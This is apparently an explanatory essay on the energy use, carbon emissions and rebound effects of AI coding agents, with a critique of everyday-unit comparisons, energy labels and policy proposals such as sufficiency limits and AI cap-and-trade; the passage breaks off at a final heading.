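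An engineer who saves an afternoon by using an agent might start three more agents (a direct rebound) or spend the company's savings on a flight to a conference (an indirect rebound). Token records would include only the extra agents.

Luccioni and colleagues also accept that the Jevons paradox has limits as an explanation, citing the economist Steve Sorrell's criticism that it oversimplifies how efficiency, economic growth and individual behaviour affect one another. They treat the paradox as holding under certain conditions, and argue that researchers need detailed studies of how people adopt AI.

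Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that a direct rebound requires both an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand. They argue that demand for computing used to reach limits, because people can watch only so many videos and markets eventually mature. Once demand levelled off, efficiency gains could keep total energy use roughly constant.

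Wiesner and colleagues argue that reasoning models have no saturation point. A model can improve its answer by working on a problem for longer, exploring more solutions and rechecking its work. Training no longer depends only on human-written text, since models can generate problems, attempt them and learn from the results. They therefore expect companies to reinvest efficiency gains in deeper reasoning and larger deployments, even if hardware becomes ten times more efficient and software a thousand times.

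This argument applies well to agents because they remove much of the limit that human attention places on use. A person can read only one chatbot answer at a time but can leave several agents working in parallel, as Hausfather did on the day he used 11 kWh. Extended reasoning can also raise the energy per task while barely changing the energy per token, as it did in Luo and colleagues' tests.

Demand still has limits. More computation can improve an answer too little to be worth the money. In the 16,000 coding runs that Bai and colleagues studied, accuracy levelled off as the cost of a run rose. Budgets also limit demand, although that limit may be high. Bain puts spending on tokens in software engineering at 1% to 2% of the cost of staff, while companies talk about raising it to 20% or 30%. At constant prices, companies would have to use at least ten times as many tokens to reach those levels.

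Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. A spending cap does not limit electricity use, because if the price of tokens halves, the same budget buys twice as many.

### What recent growth shows

Efficiency has improved quickly by several measures. The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But Bain finds that the cost per task often stays flat, because customers move to the newest model, give it harder work that takes more tokens and find more jobs for it.

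Bain also reports that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption "grew by 4.5 times". If that means 4.5 times as many tokens, the bill became 2.25 times as high. Rogelberg gives the increase as 450%, which would mean 5.5 times as many tokens and a bill 2.75 times as high. If the lower price caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be 2.2 or 2.5, well above the threshold for a Jevons paradox.

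Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls the pattern a Jevons paradox, according to Rogelberg. He points to a fall of more than 90% in the price of a token since 2023 and a doubling of spending on language models since late 2025. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity. They also measure money, while Jevons wrote about tonnes of coal. Extending the claim to electricity would require knowing how much energy each token took.

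Cheaper use can also lower the total bill. Bain describes how the telephone company AT&T, which was using 8 billion tokens a day, started sending routine tasks to small specialised models instead of the most powerful ones. AT&T reported a 90% reduction in cost and three times the throughput. If the 90% refers to the cost of each token and throughput means tokens processed, the bill fell by 70% rather than 90%, a rebound of 22% in money.

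Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI also estimates that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, who are among the heaviest users, has recently been doubling roughly every month. However, they work for the company that makes the model and may not face the prices that customers pay.

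The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures for data centres' total electricity use. It estimated that they used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports a sharp increase in 2025, despite shortages that slowed construction. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about 485 TWh, a rise of 17%.

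The IEA's 2025 report projected that data centers would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its November 2026 projection is about 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Gartner expects faster growth, from 447 TWh in 2025 to more than 1,200 TWh in 2030. These totals include ordinary services such as email, shopping and video.

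AI's electricity use can be roughly estimated from the share of data-centre electricity used by servers with AI chips. The IEA put that share at about 15% in 2024, or 62 TWh, and Gartner puts it at 31% of its 2026 total, or 175 TWh. If the two definitions match, AI's electricity use grew 2.8-fold in two years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Agent capacity and computing power grew much faster, so efficiency has offset much of that growth, but not all of it.

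### Growth that would have happened anyway

These figures do not show that efficiency caused the growth. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet, who have both studied data-centre electricity for many years, reject the Jevons paradox as an explanation of current trends. They argue that demand for AI is outpacing efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, not because efficiency has improved. On this view, people use coding agents because the agents can now fix bugs, which they could not do reliably a few years ago.

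The right comparison is between total energy now and total energy now if efficiency had not improved. Suppose that the energy per task falls threefold and use grows sixfold, so total energy doubles. Two explanations fit these numbers equally well:

| Why use grew sixfold | Total without the efficiency gain | Total with it | Effect of efficiency | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use grew only because it became cheaper | 1 | 2 | Doubled the total | 250% |
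| Use would have grown fivefold anyway, and lower prices added 20% | 5 | 2 | Cut the total by 60% | 10% |

An outside observer sees the same doubling in both cases. Applying the rebound formula to observed growth, as in the elasticity calculated from Bain's figures, assumes the explanation in the first row is correct.

But efficiency and new abilities are hard to separate, which weakens Koomey and Masanet's objection. Many engineers would pay $5.72, the price of the invented session, to have an agent fix a bug, but far fewer would pay the $96 it would cost without a cache. Some of the demand that looks like the spread of a new technology therefore exists because caching, an efficiency gain, made long sessions affordable.

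To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how use responds when only the price changes. A provider could cut the price of an unchanged model for some customers, chosen at random, and compare their use with everyone else's. Comparing use before and after the release of a cheaper model would not isolate the effect of price, because the new model is usually better as well. The randomized test would still miss indirect and economy-wide rebounds, which the provider's records don't cover.

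Published research has not yet established how large AI's rebound is, or whether it exceeds 100%. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 523 studies of AI's environmental effects. Only 11% considered systemic effects, which include rebounds, while 58% looked at a particular application, such as managing a power grid. Of the application studies, 92% were positive about AI's environmental effect, compared with 53% of the systemic studies. The main search ended in December 2024, so the review covers little research on agents.

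### Why data-centre electricity stayed flat in the 2010s

Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres grew by 550%, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to roughly 205 TWh. The energy per unit of computing therefore fell to about a sixth of its 2010 level. If efficiency had caused all the growth in computing, the formula above would give a rebound of 107%, just enough for a Jevons paradox. Wiesner and colleagues instead attribute the growth to search, cloud computing and video streaming, and argue that efficiency gains offset almost all of the extra load.

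Koomey and Masanet point out that data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which prompted companies to focus on efficiency. Growth then slowed until 2010 and almost stopped after that. They see a similar pattern in the early AI boom, when companies bought whatever chips they could get and turned to efficiency only once shortages began to constrain them. Forecasts that extended the growth of the early 2000s proved far too high, and forecasts made in 2026 could be too high for the same reason.

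Whether AI will follow the same path depends partly on how much efficiency is left to gain. Wiesner and colleagues argue that the easiest improvements have already been made. The PUE of the largest data centres has settled at around 1.1, so eliminating all cooling and other overhead would save only 9%. Koomey and Masanet note that the computing a chip can do per unit of energy doubled every 1.6 years before 2000 but every 2.6 years since. Even so, they call the remaining potential vast, because current chips are far from physical limits and better software and specialised hardware can still save much more energy. Google's 33-fold improvement in a single year supports their view.

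However, large software gains do not guarantee that total electricity use stays flat. Energy efficiency that doubles every 2.6 years improves by about 31% a year. If the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year and all of it is in constant use, electricity use still doubles each year. Better software lets each chip do more useful work, but total electricity use falls only if companies then install or run fewer chips. In the 2010s, computing grew slowly enough for efficiency to keep up. Luccioni and colleagues share Koomey and Masanet's concern about poor data and unreliable projections, but warn that AI may not follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

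### Energy that agents might replace

An agent's electricity use raises total energy use only to the extent that it doesn't replace other energy use. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which AI systems emitted 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e per page of text than human writers. The researchers who made it acknowledged that it left out rebound effects and the displacement of workers. The comparison shows a saving only if the writer's emissions stop when the model takes over the page, but most of a person's emissions continue whether or not they are writing.

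The same problem arises with a coding agent. An engineer's laptop drawing 30 watts would take 20 hours to use the 600 Wh of the invented session, so the agent would have to save more than 20 hours of laptop time to lower total electricity use through laptop savings alone. Larger savings are possible if a company closes an office or its staff travel less. If the engineer stays at the same desk and starts another session, total electricity use rises.

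Better evidence exists for AI in transport. Luccioni and colleagues cite Google's finding that route guidance in Google Maps cut emissions by 3.4% on average, though that figure leaves out any extra driving that easier navigation encourages. Some uses of AI raise emissions. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that one contract to help Exxon Mobil expand oil and gas production with AI could add emissions equal to up to 640% of Microsoft's carbon removal target for the year.

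Koomey and Masanet conclude that nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower society's energy use over the long term. They recommend measuring energy use and emissions before and after an organisation deploys an AI system, with test cases that researchers can compare. A team adopting coding agents would therefore record the electricity used by its offices, computers and test servers, and estimate the electricity used by the model. It would also check whether it produced the same software as before or much more.

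## Putting the figures into units people understand

A manager deciding whether a team should use coding agents might read that one session uses 600 Wh, emits 205 g of CO2e and processes 11.9 million tokens. Few managers would know whether those figures are large, so writers translate them into phone charges, hours of television or miles of driving. These comparisons help, but whether the result looks alarming or trivial depends largely on which everyday activity the writer picks and how much AI use they compare it with.

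### Why watt-hours mean little to most people

Journalists and researchers sometimes get these units wrong. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?*, an article on Hausfather's records, puts one of his prompts at 150 kilowatt-hours, or 600 times a chatbot query. Six hundred times Google's 0.24 Wh is 144 Wh, so the article should have given watt-hours. A prompt of 150 kWh would use as much electricity as a typical US household does in five days. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), a study of energy labels for AI, gives the energy of a query in watts, which measure power.

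*From Perception to Action* (Patkar, Rani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 77 people, about two-thirds of them academics or software developers. Almost 95% reported at least some awareness of AI's energy use. Asked how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as one full charge of an iPhone 14, they gave answers ranging from 20 to 10,000. The correct number, about 30 to 40, was not among the options. Just under half chose the nearest ones, 20 or 50. Everyone else chose 100 or more, so they thought a prompt uses much less energy than it does.

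The survey's main result, that 88.3% of respondents misjudged the energy use, comes from a different question and is too high. Patkar and colleagues asked how many times as much energy a ChatGPT query uses as a Google search, and marked the answers two, five and ten as wrong. By their own figures, 0.30 to 0.40 Wh for a query and 0.04 Wh for a search, the right answer is between 7.5 and 10, so the third of respondents who chose ten were about right.

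"Ten times a Google search" was already a common claim before those figures existed. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) examined the version then in circulation, which put a query at 3 Wh and so a search at 0.3 Wh. Both amounts have since fallen to roughly a tenth of those values, but the ratio has hardly changed. Someone who remembers only the ratio can't tell whether a query uses a lot of energy. In *On the enviromental impact of using LLMs for writing code*, Trey Hunner quotes the point made by Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, that ten times a tiny number is still tiny.

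### The 100-call session in everyday units

The table converts the invented session's 0.6 kWh and its range of 0.19 to 1.28 kWh, which reflects uncertainty about cache reads. The last row converts the session's emissions, calculated at the US average carbon intensity.

| Everyday equivalent | Assumption | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charges | 12 Wh each | 50 | 16 to 107 |
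| LED bulb | 10 W | 60 hours | 19 to 128 hours |
| Television | 96 W | 6 hours | 2 to 13 hours |
| Electric bicycle | 29 Wh a mile | 21 miles | 7 to 44 miles |
| Electric car | 290 Wh a mile | 2 miles | 0.7 to 4.4 miles |
| A US household's electricity for a day | 30 kWh | 2% | 0.6% to 4.3% |
| Petrol car, for the same CO2e | 400 g a mile | half a mile | 0.2 to 1.1 miles |

Fifty phone charges is about seven weeks of nightly charging, which sounds like a lot because a phone battery holds very little energy. Two miles in an electric car sounds like little because moving a car takes so much. A writer can therefore alarm readers by choosing the phone or the bulb, or reassure them by choosing the car or the household, without getting a number wrong. Using several comparisons of different sizes limits this effect. Giving the range matters as much, since the session might use as much energy as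 anywhere from 16 to 107 phone charges.

The mix of AI activities in an example can also affect what readers conclude. Andy Masley's *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* examines a magazine article's example of a person with an "AI habit" who, in one day, asks a chatbot 15 questions, makes ten images and attempts a five-second video three times, using 2.9 kWh in total. The article compared that with travelling more than 100 miles on an electric bicycle or about 10 in an electric car. Using the article's own estimates, Masley calculated that the questions took 29 Wh, the images 12 Wh and the videos 2,832 Wh. Giving up the chatbot would therefore save 1% of the total, compared with 98% for giving up the videos.

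The energy figure for an everyday activity also depends on its system boundary, which writers seldom state. Willison (2025) converted Altman's 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query into 5 to 10 seconds of Netflix, using the International Energy Agency's estimate of 0.12 to 0.24 kWh per hour of streaming. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley guessed that a prompt equals ten to twenty minutes of Netflix. That would mean streaming draws one or two watts, far less than any television, so he was probably counting the streaming service without the screen. The two comparisons differ by a factor of 60 to 240, although both men would agree on the energy of a prompt to within a factor of about two.

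Other conversions get the size wrong. *Open and Linked Data Model for Carbon Footprint Scenarios* (2023) cites a claim that a year of incoming e-mail emits 136 kg, the same as driving 200 miles in an average car. That implies 680 g a mile, but an average American car emits roughly 400 g from its exhaust, which would make the distance 340 miles. Hunner's figure of 300 g would make it about 450. Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* equates a hamburger, at 2 to 3 kg, with hundreds of AI queries. Generating the electricity for a 0.3 Wh chatbot answer emits about 0.1 g at the US average, so the hamburger equals 20,000 to 30,000 answers. Even at Mistral's figure of 1.14 g per reply, which includes hardware, it equals about 2,000.

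### Prompt, session, day or year

Suppose the engineer runs three sessions every working day, 250 days a year. The choice of unit then takes the television comparison from an instant to more than half a year:

| Unit of use | Electricity | Television at 96 W |
|---|---|---|
| One token, on average | 0.00005 Wh | 0.002 seconds |
| One model call | 6 Wh | under 4 minutes |
| One session | 600 Wh | 6 hours |
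| One working day | 1.8 kWh | 19 hours |
| One year | 450 kWh | 195 days without a break |

A comparison is easier to judge when both sides cover the same period. The working day of agent use equals 6% of a US household's electricity for that day. The year equals 4% of the household's year, a smaller share because the household also uses electricity at weekends. Describing the year of agent use as "15 days of electricity for a home" is correct but mixes the two periods. Two other comparisons also use matching periods. Couch's typical day of coding comes to about one dishwasher run, according to Willison, and a year of Hausfather's use comes to a little more than a year of a clothes dryer.

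AI use also looks smaller as a share of a person's carbon emissions than as a share of their electricity. Hunner calculated that Couch's day, at 1,300 Wh, is 3.7% of the average American's daily share of national electricity. Its emissions, about 715 g, are 1.6% of the average American's 44.7 kg a day. The carbon share is smaller because much of a person's footprint comes from petrol, heating fuel, food and other things that involve little electricity. For the invented session, the shares are 1.7% of electricity and 0.5% of carbon.

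Location affects only the carbon comparison. On Sweden's grid, the session uses enough electricity to drive an electric car two miles, but emits less carbon than driving a petrol car 100 metres. Counting hardware and training raises the session's emissions at the US average to between 367 and 1,601 g, equivalent to 0.9 to 4 miles of driving. This overstates the equivalent distance, because the figure of 400 g a mile excludes emissions from making the car and refining its fuel.

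A comparison can also switch from one person's use to a whole population's without making this clear. Masley, in his essay on the magazine article, calculated that a billion ChatGPT messages a day, plus images, would use less electricity than Lexington, a Massachusetts town of 35,000 people, and called the amount incredibly small. Cal Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, multiplied 2.5 billion prompts a day by Google's 0.24 Wh and got about 600 MWh a day. He wrote that over a year this is roughly the household electricity of a small city, and gave the comparison as a reason not to dismiss the total. The two comparisons are almost the same, but they will leave readers with opposite impressions.

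Flights are a worse unit, because "a flight" can mean the whole plane's emissions or one passenger's share. Masley's *a history of the data center panic* criticises a much-cited article that compared training one AI model with 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. The article does not make clear whether it means passengers or planes, and with 300 people on board, the two readings differ by a factor of 300.

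### Google's nine seconds of television

Vahdat and Dean compared the energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt with watching television for less than nine seconds. The comparison holds for a television that draws about 96 watts. Google could have used its narrower estimate of 0.10 Wh, which would have given a more flattering figure of less than four seconds. According to a footnote in the post, the estimate does not represent every Gemini text prompt, and no independent third party had verified the data.

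The comparison's weakness is its unit of work, "a prompt". Many readers will take this to mean whatever they do with AI, but Google measured the median text prompt to a chatbot in May 2025. Google also reported that energy per prompt fell 33-fold over the preceding year, so the equivalent for May 2024 would have been almost five minutes of television. Ketan Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, objects that Google's paper has "at Google scale" in its title but gives the impact of a single text query.

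Altman made a similar choice for ChatGPT. In a passage Willison quotes, he compares the average query to running an oven for a little over one second, or an efficient light bulb for a couple of minutes. Both comparisons are consistent with 0.34 Wh, and both sound small because one query uses little energy compared with almost any household appliance. At the same rates, the invented session would run the oven for half an hour or the bulb for two and a half days.

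Everyday comparisons mislead when someone multiplies the energy of a typical prompt by a number of prompts. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* criticises a Washington Post article that equated a median query with one second of microwave use, and 100 questions with heating a burrito. In the paper's model of requests to leading AI models, the median request uses 0.297 Wh but the mean is 0.797 Wh, because a minority of long reasoning requests use most of the energy. The most energy-intensive tenth of requests accounts for 58% of the total. On average, 100 requests drawn from that mix would use as much energy as running the microwave for about four and a half minutes, rather than 100 seconds.

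That correction still leaves out the extra model calls that some messages trigger. In the paper's scenarios for Australian universities, each visible message leads to 1.13 model calls now and 2.17 by 2030 if universities adopt AI heavily. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible messages therefore underestimates the total by a factor of about 3.4 now and about 15 in 2030. These factors come from a model based on assumed tasks and undisclosed hardware, and another passage in the paper gives a factor of two to six. The direction of the error is therefore more reliable than its size.

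The burrito comparison does not work for an agent. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts used an estimated 170 kWh, or about 15 kWh per hundred, enough to run a microwave for about 18 hours.

### Does one person's use matter?

Masley estimates in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* that a person would need about 1,000 prompts to raise their emissions by 1%. Someone who spent a day typing them would probably emit less than usual, because they would not be driving. Much advice to the public still treats each query as a small wrong. ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026), for example, opens by telling readers that every online query increases their environmental footprint. In the Carnegie Endowment interview, Masley describes a friend who tries to help the climate by closing a laptop three and a half minutes early each day, which he calls hopeless.

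Several sources with more academic standing on energy or policy agree. Ritchie examined the numbers and wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that she had stopped worrying about individual use and that her readers should too. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge sees little sense in discouraging people from using ChatGPT for environmental reasons and would rather they insulated their homes. Roling, quoted in Kellogg Insight, says eating two fewer hamburgers a year would offset his own AI use.

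In *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact* (Times Higher Education), Innes grants that a chatbot query emits a fraction of a gram even on generous assumptions, and that this is small next to a cheeseburger. He objects that "negligible" describes one prompt, not necessarily billions of them. But he overstates the number of prompts. He describes a couple of billion people each sending a hundred or so a day, while his own source gives 2.5 billion a day from roughly 900 million weekly users, fewer than three each. He asks readers to demand accountability from developers rather than feel guilty.

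The two sides therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Masley also expects AI to become a very large part of the electricity grid, and he wants much stricter regulation of AI companies. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* takes the same position, treating each person's use as negligible and total use as the real concern. The remaining dispute is whether small personal choices cause data centres to be built. Ritchie acknowledges the counter-argument that users' combined demand drives the investment. Dan Taylor-Watt, in *Contextualising AI assistants' environmental impact*, replies that companies are building for computing they believe they might need in future, so everyday chat will account for a shrinking share of AI's energy use. If he is right, giving up a chatbot changes little, and a personal footprint is the wrong measure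 for judging data centre construction.

Personal comparisons also hide where electricity demand is concentrated. The Bennett School recounts how the ammunition maker Nammo could not expand production for Ukraine because a data centre supporting TikTok had taken the spare electricity in its part of Norway. Each TikTok viewer's share of that electricity was tiny, but together they drew on one grid.

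Agents weaken Masley's case in a different way, because his reassurance rests on the fact that almost nobody has time to type 1,000 prompts in a day. The invented session uses as much electricity as 2,000 chatbot answers, and the engineer can start it with one sentence and leave it running. The typical-query paper puts the AI use of a whole Australian university with 20,000 students at about 17 MWh a year (range 3 to 47 MWh). That is less than two American homes use, which supports Masley and Ritchie on ordinary use. But 38 engineers each running three such sessions a day would use the same amount. Taylor-Watt also makes an exception for agents. He remains concerned about careless use of them and about AI video.

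Heavy use of agents accounts for a few per cent of an American's electricity use and a smaller share of their emissions. Hunner says Couch's 1.6% is "not enormous but it's certainly measurable", and would still rather people ate less meat and dairy than worried about coding agents.

### Calculators, labels and dashboards

Showing an energy grade can change which AI model people choose. Klesel and Messer offered 365 people in the United Kingdom two models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Of those who saw just the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model. Others also saw an energy grade like those on European appliances, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one, and 39.3% of them chose the three-star model. People with stronger environmental attitudes responded more. The effect is probably smaller outside an experiment. Klesel and Messer note that telling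 households how their energy use compares with their neighbours' typically cuts it by about 2%.

Both options ran the same model, GPT-4o mini, so the label saved no electricity. People who chose the option labelled efficient still rated it lower, with a median satisfaction of 5.33 against 6.00 for the other option. The three stars may explain this as well as the energy grade, and the people who chose that option may already have differed from the others. Either way, a company that labels a model "efficient" risks persuading users that it is worse.

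A grade also doesn't show how much energy was used. A typical participant sent four or five prompts, which at 0.3 Wh each would use about a tenth of a phone charge. Grades work better for light bulbs than for models. As Klesel and Messer point out, a 75-watt incandescent bulb and an 11-watt LED give the same light, so the buyer loses nothing by choosing the LED. But two models given the same bug may not both fix it, and a label based on energy per query would not show this.

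Patkar and colleagues built a chatbot that showed an energy estimate with each reply, a dashboard of past use and a switch between three models. Users could see their energy use in a familiar unit, such as phone charges. Eleven people used it for five days. They used an estimated 165 Wh, 47% less than the 309 Wh estimated for using the largest model throughout. That saved about 2.6 Wh per person per day, or a fifth of a phone charge. The saving is calculated from token formulas and assumes that everyone would otherwise have chosen the largest model every time.

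The participants' comments are more useful than the percentage. One wrote that plain energy figures did not help much and asked for something that "speaks a bit more to the heart". Another wanted to see current use in the chat itself. Participants opened the dashboard 41 times, mostly on the first day. The largest model handled under a quarter of the prompts but used 89% of the energy, and three heavy users accounted for 77% of the total. A display that treats every user and prompt alike therefore directs most of its feedback to users and prompts where little energy can be saved.

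Learning about AI's footprint does not reliably lead people to use it less. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), nine people aged 18 to 24 tried a display of their ChatGPT footprint, and seven rated how much they had learned at four or five out of five. The nine people's combined queries rose from 113 a week to 134. Four people asked more, four asked fewer and one asked the same number. Three of the four whose use rose had previously asked at most one question a week, so they may have been trying out the tool.

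Public dashboards can mislead through the way they add up figures. *Every query has a carbon cost*, a site based on benchmark results for 206 models, converts each model's energy into seconds of light from a 10-watt bulb and marks its CO2 figures as estimates. It also ranks developers by the total energy of all their listed models. OpenAI comes first because it has the most models on the list, as the site explains. A developer could therefore move up this ranking by releasing a very efficient model. The site calculates emissions by multiplying every model's energy by the same 417 g per kWh, so its carbon charts contain the same information as its energy charts.

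A calculator for agents has to do more than a chatbot calculator. It should have a separate input for each type of token, include the success rate and give its result as a range.

### A checklist for an honest statement

Someone publishing a figure for an agent can avoid most of these problems by including five things:

- The unit of work, such as a session or a successful task, with the number of model calls it involved. "A prompt" is not enough for an agent.
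- The boundary. The statement should list what the figure covers and what it omits, and mention whether anyone measured the electricity or estimated it from tokens.
- A range, with the assumption that causes most of it.
- The total for everyone who will use the agent over a stated period, calculated from average use and not from the median.
- A comparison of the same kind: electricity with electricity or carbon with carbon, over the same period, for the same group of people and with a similar boundary.

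The last item rules out many popular comparisons, including hamburgers for electricity and a year of one person's use against a day of a household's. A good candidate is often something that the same team already uses for the same work. For the invented session, take a team of 20 engineers who each run three sessions a day and work on 30-watt laptops for eight hours, 250 days a year. Their statement could read:

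> One coding session of about 100 model calls uses an estimated 600 Wh of electricity, or about 860 Wh per bug fixed. The session could use anywhere from 190 to 1,280 Wh, depending mainly on how much energy cached text takes. We estimated this from token records, counting the provider's servers and building overheads but not training, hardware manufacture or our own computers. Our team of 20 will run about 15,000 sessions this year, using about 9,000 kWh (2,900 to 19,200 kWh) and emitting about 3 tonnes of CO2e at the US average carbon intensity. Our laptops will use about 1,200 kWh in the same year.

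## Deciding whether and how to run an agent

An efficiency figure shows how many tokens or how much energy or carbon an agent uses to do a task. It doesn't show whether the task is worth doing, whether everyone's combined use stays within a limit, or who has to live next to the power plant. Researchers who consider efficiency an incomplete goal start from these questions.

### What efficiency leaves out

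Wright, Igel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Is Not Enough* that engineers should keep improving efficiency, which can cut emissions, but should not equate it with environmental sustainability. Their first reason is that less computation doesn't always mean less energy, and less energy doesn't always mean less carbon. In data on 423,000 image-recognition networks, those that ran faster or had fewer parameters did not reliably use less energy.

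They also argue that people use up the savings from one stage of a model's life at another. A researcher who makes a model efficient enough to train on one GPU may then train it for longer, on more data and with more settings, and use more energy overall than a short search with the original model. An engineer with an efficient agent can do the same by starting five sessions on one bug and keeping the best patch.

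Their last reason is hardware manufacturing, which accounts for about 10% of emissions in data centres but 40% to 80% for devices such as phones. Moving a small model onto a device can therefore save electricity but still increase emissions if people replace the device sooner.

Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, turn a similar criticism into five tests for claims that AI or a data centre is becoming sustainable:

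| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Metric | Does the claim concern a total, or only a rate such as energy per query? |
| Boundary | Does it count hardware, water, waste and effects on neighbours? |
| Reinvestment | Did the saving reduce use, or pay for more of it? |
| Burden shifting | Did the burden fall, or move to another place, time or account? |
| Governance | Does a binding limit keep the total down? |

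Gujral and colleagues illustrate the metric test with Google, which reported more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, while its data centres' electricity use grew by 27% in 2024. They write that a claim which fails the tests but still presents a system as sustainable "begins to function as greenwashing", whatever the company's motives.

The governance test is so strict that a company whose total emissions fell every year would still fail it if it had no binding limit. The metric test also does not account for how much more electricity Google would have used without the improvement.

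Local harm is the clearest gap in efficiency figures. Wiesner and colleagues describe the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, reportedly powered mainly by gas turbines, many of them thought to lack full permits. They cite substantial local air pollution and protests from residents. An agent running there could use very little energy per token, but the people who breathe the exhaust are mostly not its users. Halving the energy per token would help those residents only if xAI then ran fewer turbines.

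### Sufficiency and absolute limits

Sufficiency starts with the question of how much use is enough. Gujral and colleagues adopt a definition of digital sufficiency that covers any strategy for lowering the absolute amount of energy and resources computing demands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, puts sufficiency first, efficiency second and renewable energy third. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) applies that order to AI, advising people to decide first whether they need it at all and then to pick the least damaging tool that will do.

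CeRAI, an Indian research centre, sets out similar principles in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). It recommends using AI only where it demonstrably beats a cheaper alternative, such as a fixed rule or a form. It also calls on every programme to declare an absolute limit on its resource use and report against it, and it does not count efficiency gains as frugal if they are used to increase volume.

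Gujral and colleagues would require anyone who wants to expand to show that a new data centre lowers total harm. Read literally, this would block almost all construction, since a new data centre rarely lowers total electricity use by itself. They also propose caps on electricity use, approvals tied to new renewable supply, and a requirement to justify new chips against the use of existing ones. When power or water runs short, they would put public-interest and scientific work ahead of discretionary features. For users, they reject personal austerity and suggest slower modes that use less computation and products that don't call a model automatically.

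Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, add the question of who can afford to take part. Cheaper models let small laboratories and poorer countries use and build AI, but wider use raises the total. Their framework, CARAML (Climate and Resource Aware Machine Learning), has recommendations at five levels:

- Individual researchers should judge a model by its performance relative to the resources it uses.
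- The research community should register large experiments in advance, to avoid wasteful repetition.
- Companies should accept a regulatory limit on AI's total carbon emissions.
- Governments should require impact assessments for AI like those for construction projects.
- International bodies should widen access to computing that is also sustainable.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues note that individuals have the most freedom to act but the least influence. Their framework doesn't specify how large the carbon limit should be or how to divide it between those with plenty of computing and those with little, which is where its two aims conflict. Their main evidence is also weaker than they suggest. They cite a 2,800% rise in the popularity of DeepSeek's models as a response to lower costs, but the models were also new, capable and free to download.

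Wiesner and colleagues identify two effective ways to limit rebounds: caps on resource use and taxes on environmental damage. A cap fixes the quantity and lets the price vary, while a tax does the opposite. Caps could include "compute budgets" for people and institutions. A tax has to be large to influence users. One proposed tax on data centres, $0.052 per kWh, would add about 3 cents to the hypothetical session, which costs $5.72. It would affect data centre operators much more, because their electricity bills might rise by half.

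### Cap-and-trade for AI

In an ordinary carbon market, a regulator issues a fixed number of allowances, each company needs enough to cover its emissions, and companies can trade them. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a version for the computation that companies use to serve customers. They leave out training because they think a cap on it would harm research. Companies would receive free allowances, so that they have less reason to move abroad:

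allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of arithmetic operations a company performs, and the benchmark is the power per operation that the regulator considers efficient. The regulator can adjust the assistance factor to reward clean power or penalise past violations. A company that beats the benchmark can sell its leftover allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less under this allowance system. In their model, each extra operation improves a company's AI by less than the one before, but costs the same amount, a. The company's best choice is (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where k describes how quickly the benefit levels off. If each operation also uses up an allowance worth b, the best choice falls to (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and b equal to a, computation falls by 29%.

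The number of allowances does not appear in the second formula. The reduction comes entirely from the price b, so in this model the scheme works like a tax. The proof also treats each company's allowances as fixed, but the distribution formula gives more to a company that computes more. A company exactly at the benchmark, with an assistance factor of 1, gets enough allowances to cover all its operations. If it doubles its operations, its allowances eventually double too.

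The proposal therefore rewards efficient chips but does not cap the total. It also does little to reward better software, since a model that answers with half as many operations gets half as many allowances. The European Union's carbon market also uses benchmarks to share out free allowances, but it sets a declining total for the whole market. Adding a similar total to the AI scheme would make it a real cap.

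Bornstein and Bedi also present the opposing arguments that regulation might slow economic growth and that strict limits might weaken a country that considers leadership in AI essential to its security. They cite an estimate that regulation cut US growth by about 0.8% a year from 1980 to 2012, but the estimate covers all regulation, so it is weak evidence about the effect of an electricity cap on AI.

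### The case for efficiency and clean power

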